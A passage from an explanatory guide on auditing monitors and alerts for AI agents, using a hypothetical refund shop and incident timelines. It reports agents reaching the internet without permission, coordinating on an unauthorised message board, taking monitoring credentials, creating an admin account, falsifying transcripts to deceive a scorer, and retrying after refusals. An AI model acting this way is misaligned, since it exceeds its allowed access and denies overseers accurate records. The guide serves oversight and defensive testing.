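Spare time on paper doesn't prevent delays either. If alerts arrive at random and she handles them in order, queueing theory gives the average wait before she starts on one:

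W = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here s is the time each alert takes, and ρ is the share of the shift that alerts take up. An R1 alert that arrives 2.5 minutes after the refund can wait at most 14.5 minutes (30 − 2.5 − 12 − 1), and waiting that long uses up the safety margin.

| Alerts per shift | Share of the shift filled | Average wait | Alerts that wait more than 14.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2 minutes | 3% |
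| 20 | 50% | 6 minutes | 14% |
| 30 | 75% | 18 minutes | 43% |
| 40 | 100% | No stable average | No stable share |

These are long-run averages, so a single shift can be better or worse. Even when handling alerts takes up only half the shift, about one refund in seven would be lost because of waiting.

Limiting the number of alerts doesn't solve this by itself. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems in plants, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for a control-room operator, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The shop's 40 alerts a shift come to one every 12 minutes, which is within the acceptable range. But the guide's rates are meant for alarms that an operator can usually deal with quickly, such as a high tank level. If each alert means reading a conversation, the shop has to count minutes of work as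 well as alerts.

Adding a monitor can therefore cause responses to existing alerts to miss their deadline. Suppose the shop starts checking the contents of outgoing messages, which adds 20 alerts to a shift that already had 20. R1 hasn't changed, but its alerts now wait behind the new ones. After such a change, the auditor should measure response times again, and should time the work from when the employee opens an alert. The response times in the pager log already include waiting, so using them in the formula would count the wait twice.

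The cheapest remedy is to have the employee handle urgent alerts first. An R1 alert would then wait at most 12 minutes while she finishes the alert she is working on. In the worst case, the refund is cancelled after 27.5 minutes (2.5 + 12 + 12 + 1), which is just soon enough unless two R1 alerts arrive close together. A second employee would help more, but the company would have to pay another salary.

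Reviewers may spend most of their time on alerts about legitimate activity. Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 of its own AI agent sessions that its detector had flagged as possible misuse. It confirmed 21, or 3.4%, and found 561 were authorised work. The remaining 28 were possible detections or needed more context, so the true share could be as high as 8%. At 12 minutes each, the 610 reviews would take 122 hours, or almost six hours for each confirmed case. These are the vendor's own figures, and Snowflake says they don't represent the detector's accuracy in production. They also exclude any cases the detector missed, because Snowflake reviewed only flagged sessions.

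Many of Snowflake's flagged sessions contained work that looks like an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports something similar from interviews with security analysts, who said that many alarms correctly reported an event that had a legitimate explanation. A more sensitive detector won't help with these alarms, because the missing information is whether someone authorised the work. If the shop's alert about a large refund includes the relevant lines of the approval log, the employee may need one minute instead of 12.

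### The objection to real-time supervision

Some researchers doubt that people can supervise agents in real time at all. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the difficulty goes beyond training or staffing. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a professor. She could check each action, but then she might as well write the emails herself, and if she looks only at overall patterns, she may recognise a harm only after it has happened.

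One proposal is that oversight should also take place before and after the agent acts. The professor first sets out what the agent may do, what it must respect and when it must involve her. Afterwards, she inspects the results and improves the instructions. The shop already does some of this through its written rules and audit.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that the more work an agent does, the less its user practises the skills needed to judge that work, and that people who approve one request after another stop reading them. Much of their evidence concerns users who approve an agent's actions in advance, so it applies less directly to an employee who receives only occasional alerts. But that employee can still forget how to judge a refund if agents have handled them all for a year. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, so each employee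 at the shop could process refunds by hand one morning a month.

Both papers support keeping some live oversight. Mitchell and colleagues want it during execution because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures beforehand. Baum and colleagues keep it for conditions that the instructions define in advance, such as a tripwire or high uncertainty. Alerts on listed violations work in much the same way. Both groups therefore mainly dispute how much human-on-the-loop oversight can accomplish.

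The strength of the objection depends on the time to harm. It holds for R3, where no one can act before the data has gone. It is weak for R4, where the manager has days to respond. For R1, software could block any refund above 500 euros until it finds an approval, with the alert as a backup. R2 is hard because a person has to judge whether the refunds are fraudulent, and the money leaves within half an hour.

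In such cases, the best fix is for the payment system to keep holding the fourth refund past the usual 30 minutes until someone decides. A slow response then delays a refund but no longer loses one. If an agent's actions can't be held one at a time, the equivalent is to pause the agent when an alert goes unanswered.

The more alerts are false, the more legitimate customers these holds delay. If the shop's alerts were genuine as rarely as Snowflake's, about 29 out of every 30 holds would affect legitimate customers, some of whom would wait until morning. A hold should therefore cover as little as possible. If an unanswered alert stopped the whole fleet, a prankster could shut down the shop's refunds every night by setting off alerts.

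An automatic hold can also make people careless, since nothing bad seems to happen when they ignore an alert. The shop should count how often the hold expires without a decision and treat a rising number as a sign that it needs more staff or fewer alerts. The auditor also has to test the hold by planting a fourth refund, asking the employee on shift to leave the alert unanswered, and checking after 31 minutes that the money is still in the shop's account.

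## Gaps that go unnoticed and how to look for them

Planted violations and drills test the monitoring in places the auditor already knows about, but violations can go on for weeks in places nobody thought to test. Most knowledge of these gaps comes from incidents that companies have disclosed and a few field studies. These cases show which gaps recur but not how common each one is, because a company can only disclose an incident that somebody eventually noticed.

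A detection rule is broken if it can no longer raise an alert, for example because the log it reads has changed. Many published estimates of how many rules are broken come from companies that sell software for finding them, and a high number helps these companies sell it. Virkud and colleagues had no such interest when they studied three security products, but they examined what the rules were meant to detect, not whether the rules still worked in customers' systems. An organisation will learn more by testing its own rules.

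### The Hugging Face incident as a detection timeline

The most detailed public record of a detection failure by an AI developer is OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which gives many of the events to the minute. These are the ones that matter for detection:

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
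| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff investigate but let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, staff open a security incident and later take the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the outside internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
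| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved in the attack |

The alert on 19 July came about 11.5 days after the internet access on 8 July, and more than a week after agents first took data from Hugging Face. If the onset is the first outside access the report lists, on 26 May at 18:24, the delay was almost 54 days.

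Strictly speaking, even 11.5 days understates the delay, because the breach of Hugging Face never produced an alert at OpenAI. An alert has to be about the violation in question, and the one on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. Nothing connected it to Hugging Face at the time. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only while investigating something else. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

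Staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Meanwhile, the agents kept working. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later.

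OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives one reason for the delay. The company monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI's replay suggests that its expanded monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach.

Missing monitors can't explain everything, because people saw signs of trouble on three occasions. The team that noticed the message board in May didn't get the news to those who handled the July outage. On 27 June, the staff who investigated the alert correctly traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken over a service with administrator rights. They repaired it, but those in charge didn't know what the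 message board meant. The agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says "should have". Stopping the run on 27 June would have given OpenAI two weeks to find out what its agents were doing before they took anything from Hugging Face. Nobody can know whether it would have prevented the breach, since a later evaluation might have gone the same way.

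### What Anthropic found in its old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, a model had gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. Four runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All three involved a test environment belonging to a partner company, Irregular. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

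The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, until Anthropic found it on 24 July. The search took a day. The evidence was in the transcripts, but no monitor had read it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. In one incident, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, so a review weeks later couldn't have prevented the damage.

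Anthropic did check some evaluations at the time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored some high-risk ones in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is a poor way to find something this rare. Suppose the company had checked a random 5% of the 141,006 runs and recognised every incident it saw. The chance that the sample contained none of the six affected runs would have been

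0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

To have a 95% chance of including at least one, Anthropic would have had to check about 39% of the runs. Sampling works for R4's bad refunds, which happen every day, but software has to read everything to catch rare, severe violations.

The July review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The review had covered only runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and it left out one batch because that belief was wrong. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the batch in August while preparing material for METR's investigation. The incident had therefore gone unnoticed for at least six months. Selecting runs from records of actual network connections would have been safer than relying on how people thought they had set up the environments.

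Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. SecurityWeek reports only that it found none "of comparable or greater severity", so it may have found milder ones.

Before the January incident became public, US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic points out that it found them in a proactive review. Both statements can be true, since the company began that review only after a competitor's announcement. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. An auditor should ask the same questions about every environment where agents run.

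### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Sometimes a system sends warnings to the right people and nobody treats them as warnings. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after its trading software flooded the market with orders for about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error before the market opened at 9:30. The first went out at about 8:01, so anyone who understood it would have had almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss.

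But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they came in. The emails arrived in good time, so a test that measured only delivery would have passed. They failed as alerts because nobody had the job of acting on them. Even reading them might not have been enough, because they referred to the error by the name of an old software function, which would have meant little to anyone who didn't know the code.

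### Eight gaps and a check for each

The cases suggest eight places where an auditor should look:

| Gap | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside the monitoring | OpenAI's evaluations | Compare the monitor's count of the work with a count from another source |
| A partner's environment | Irregular's test environment | Plant a violation at the partner and time the alert to the organisation's own staff |
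| Signals that nobody treats as alerts | Knight Capital's emails | After planting a violation, search every log, inbox and dashboard for traces of it |
| Dismissed alerts | OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Have someone else judge a random sample of dismissed alerts |
| Patterns visible only across agents | OpenAI's message board | Spread a planted pattern over systems that keep separate counts |
| Slow persistence | Repeated attempts to get past a refusal | Plant a sequence with several days between the steps |
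| Logs that the agent can edit | Falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident | Have a test agent try to change its own records |
| Monitors that stop silently | A rule whose data feed has failed | Set up heartbeats, then stop the monitor on purpose |

To find work that isn't being monitored, the auditor needs a count from someone who has no part in the monitoring. The shop pays an AI supplier for every conversation its agents have. If the supplier's bill lists 42,000 conversations for a month and the monitor has read 40,000, she looks for the other 2,000. They might come from a new version of the agents that two engineers are testing on real customers. The engineers may think such a small experiment doesn't need monitoring yet, but these agents issue real refunds.

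Partners are harder to check because each side can believe that the other is watching. Suppose the shop hires an outside company to run extra refund agents in December. The company monitors them, as the contract requires, but its alerts go to its own supervisor, who emails the shop on the next working day. The auditor can detect this delay, which the contract doesn't show, by planting a refund of 620 euros and measuring how long the alert takes to reach the shop's own employee.

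The auditor should also test the boundaries the partner describes. If the contract says that the extra agents can't open the shop's full customer database, a test agent should try to open the record of an invented customer. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment has no unintended internet access. It also asks them to run a monitor that is given the limits of the exercise and, when a run exceeds them, alerts a person and ends the run. The monitor is necessary because some tests need the internet, and checking for an open connection doesn't help with those. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

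### Warnings that go nowhere

Each time the auditor plants a violation, she can also search for signals like Knight's. She knows the account, the amount and the time, so she can check every log, shared inbox and dashboard the shop has. The 620-euro refund might appear on a list of unusual payments that the accounting software emails to the bookkeepers each night. If that list contains violations that the monitor misses, the shop should route those entries to someone who can act. It shouldn't turn every such message into an alert, because the employee on shift can handle only a limited number.

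People also notice odd behaviour, as the OpenAI team did in May. The auditor can test what happens to such observations by asking an engineer to tell her manager that an agent has been doing something odd, and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who can pause the agents. The engineer and the auditor must keep the test secret, and the behaviour she describes should be harmless but serious enough to pass on. In many organisations the report will get no further than the first manager, who may reasonably think it isn't urgent.

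Dismissed alerts rarely get a second look. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. At the shop, a colleague who doesn't know the original decision could judge a random sample of dismissed alerts, using only the information available at the time. As with the planted refunds, if 59 randomly chosen dismissals all turn out to be correct, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all dismissals are correct.

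For each alert, the colleague should judge both whether there was a violation and whether it was right to let the agents continue. The staff who handled the alert of 27 June got the facts right, so a check that looked only for alerts wrongly dismissed as false alarms would have passed their decision. Under OpenAI's new rule, teams should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so it could have changed the outcome in June only if the alert had seemed that severe.

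It would also have helped if one person had known about all three warnings. The shop can keep one searchable record of alerts and odd observations, and require the employee to look up the account and the agent before she dismisses anything. To test this, the auditor can plant two related warnings a week apart, on different shifts, and see whether the employee who gets the second warning finds the first.

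### Patterns, persistence and altered records

The message board is the clearest example of a violation that a monitor can miss by looking at one agent at a time. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in less than six days. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so the expected number of messages was zero, and a monitor that only counted messages could have raised an alert at the first one.

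For the shop, the auditor checks which agents the rolling count for R2 covers. It may cover all the agents that answer written messages but not a separate fleet that answers the phone and keeps its own count in its own database. If the auditor has two agents in each fleet each issue one refund to the same account within 24 hours, the customer gets four refunds but each count reaches only two.

Persistent agents are hard to detect because each attempt may look minor and the attempts may be far apart. The OpenAI agent that sought another route to Australian Medicare data after a refusal reportedly did so in June 2026, but the case came to light only in August. A refused request is often the earliest evidence of what an agent is trying to do, but people tend to log it and move on because it looks like a success for the security system.

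The Hugging Face timeline contains at least two such early signs. On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet and failed, and 18 days later others succeeded. After the repair in July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed about 35 hours before one succeeded. An alert about the failed July attempts would have arrived before the violation. Alerts about every refused request would overwhelm the staff, though, so it makes sense to start with boundaries that agents have no good reason to test.

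A monitor can connect attempts that are far apart only if it keeps its records long enough. Suppose the shop adds a rule that after two refusals for the same order, only an employee may grant the refund. The auditor plays a customer who asks for her money back on days 1, 5, 9 and 13, with a new story each time. If the monitor keeps conversations for seven days, it never has more than two of the four requests on record at once, so it can't detect that the agent that finally grants the refund has broken the rule. The auditor can often find this gap without running a test, by comparing the period each rule covers with the shortest time that any part of the monitoring keeps its records.

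Agents may also alter the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had successfully falsified parts of the record of its actions, though always on a small scale. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, which doesn't mean that 20% tried to. As far as the investigators could tell, the intended target was the test's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI found that its monitors' logs were unaffected. Both findings can be true if the monitors use a different record, but an auditor would want to compare the two records.

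At the shop, a test agent with ordinary permissions should try to change, delete and switch off its own logs. The auditor can also pick a day at random and compare the refunds in the agents' transcripts with those in the payment log, which the agents can't edit. Any refund that appears in only one of them needs an explanation. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool's sensors, so the auditor should also list every person and system that can change a rule, silence an alert or stop the monitor, and check that no agent is on the list.

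### Heartbeats for monitors

When a monitor stops working, the employee on shift gets no alerts, just as she would if it were working and had found no problems. To make the difference visible, the monitor can send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that shows it is still running. A separate program alerts the employee if the message doesn't arrive. That program needs its own server and its own way of reaching her, because otherwise one failure could stop alerts from both.

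The heartbeat interval must be short enough to meet the alert deadline. Suppose R1's monitor stops just as an agent issues an unapproved refund. The employee can still stop the payout by searching the held payouts herself, provided she learns within 12 minutes that the monitor is down and the search takes no longer than handling an ordinary alert. If the monitor sends a heartbeat every four minutes and two missing heartbeats trigger an alert, she learns within nine minutes, including up to a minute for delivery. With a heartbeat every five minutes and an alert after three missing ones, she might not learn for more than 15 minutes, which is too late.

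A heartbeat tests only the parts of the system that it passes through. If Prometheus sends it, the heartbeat shows that Prometheus is running and can reach the employee, but the payment system may have stopped supplying data. So the monitor should also report how many refunds it has read, and the shop should compare that number with the number in the payment log. This also catches partial failures. When OpenAI's monitoring failed to review about a tenth of the coding traffic it was meant to cover, the monitor was presumably still running and would have passed a heartbeat test.

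During the day, when the shop issues about 40 refunds an hour, an hour without any is a sure sign of a fault. At night there might be only two an hour. If they arrive at random, about 14% of night hours will have none, and an alert after each of those hours would soon annoy the people who receive it. Test records are more useful at night. A script can add one to the payment feed every few minutes, marked so that it is left out of the accounts, and check that the monitor has read it.

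None of this proves that the rule itself still works. To test the rule, the shop needs an event that should trigger a real alert, such as the unapproved refund that the script plants every night. The auditor should also test the heartbeat by stopping the monitor without telling the employee on shift. The alert about a stopped monitor is rarely used, so it may still go to an engineer who has left.

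### Why a passed audit expires

The 118 planted refunds tested the software, the agents and the staff as they were between April and June. Any of these can change without anyone considering the effect on the monitoring.

A change in a log's format is the most common cause of unnoticed gaps. Suppose an update to the payment system renames the field "amount" to "amount_eur". A rule that looks for unapproved refunds with an "amount" above 500 no longer finds any. Depending on the software, it may report an error or treat the missing number as no violation. If the update instead changed the unit from euros to cents, the rule would raise an alert for every unapproved refund above five euros, and somebody would fix it within the hour. People quickly repair faults that cause too many alerts, so the faults that last for months tend to be those that stop alerts.

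New tools allow violations that the old list doesn't cover. If the shop lets its agents issue vouchers as well as refunds, an agent can give a customer a 700-euro voucher that never appears in the payment log. The monitor for R1 still works as it did during the audit. Whoever added vouchers has to decide whether R1 covers them, and then the auditor has to trace and test the new route.

A monitor can become less effective when the model it watches is replaced, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, so a monitor that read the reasoning had plenty of evidence. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to read. A monitor that relies on reasoning may therefore miss the same behaviour in a newer model, even if it had an excellent detection rate on an earlier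 model in the last audit. Monitors that check actions, such as the rule for unapproved refunds, don't have this problem.

Repairs can also give false reassurance. When OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in July, it closed the route that the agents had used, but they found another within two days. A test that only repeats the old route will pass even if the agents can still get out by another, so testers should check whether an agent can reach the internet by any route, and whether an alert arrives if it does.

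OpenAI similarly says that security gaps in general often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. In the second case, no single change would look like a reason to repeat the audit, so the organization needs to test regularly as well as after particular events.

### When to repeat the tests

The audit report should list the events that make its results out of date. For the shop, the list might look like this:

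| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A log, field or data feed changes | One planted violation for each rule that uses it |
| The agents get a new tool, permission or type of work | The list of violations and the design review, then planted violations that use the new tool |
| A new model runs the agents | The estimate of the time to harm, and the full series of tests wherever a monitor reads conversations or reasoning |
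| Someone changes a monitor's rule, threshold, instructions or model | Replays and the full series for that monitor |
| The rota, the pager or the recipient changes | One planted violation on each affected shift |
| A partner starts running agents or changes its environment | The boundary test and a planted violation at the partner |
| An incident happens, in the shop or elsewhere | A search of old records for the same thing, then a planted version of it |
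| Nothing on this list happens for a month | One planted violation for each rule except R4, whose test takes days and can wait for the yearly audit |

Incidents elsewhere are on the list because Anthropic found its cases only after reading about OpenAI's. If another shop announces that its agents have leaked customers' addresses, it takes little effort to search last year's messages for similar leaks.

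Repeating all 59 tests after every small change is usually unnecessary. If a change has broken the alert completely, a single planted violation will show it. If the change causes half the alerts to go missing, three planted violations have an 87.5% chance of exposing the fault. Three will probably not reveal a fault that loses one alert in 20, so a change to the monitor itself calls for the full series.

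How often to run the regular tests depends on what a silent fault would cost. If a fault can begin at any time and the next test always exposes it, it lasts on average half the interval between tests. With an interval of T days and a loss of c euros a day while the monitor is broken, the average loss per fault is

(T / 2) × c

Suppose the agents issue two unapproved 700-euro refunds a week, and the shop loses the money whenever no alert arrives. A silent fault would then cost 200 euros a day, which averages about 3,000 euros per fault with monthly tests and about 100 euros with nightly tests. A script can plant R1's refund every night for almost nothing, so nightly tests are clearly worth it for R1. Planting a pattern for R2 takes a person some preparation, so the manager may decide that testing it once a month is enough.

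A list of events helps only if somebody notices when one occurs. The simplest way to ensure this is to build the test into the process for making changes, so that engineers can't put a new log format or tool into service until a planted violation has produced its alert. That won't catch changes made by others, such as an AI supplier, which may switch the agents to a newer model that the shop might learn of from a newsletter weeks later. The monitor should therefore record the model's version with every conversation, if the supplier provides it, and alert the owner of the tests when the version changes.
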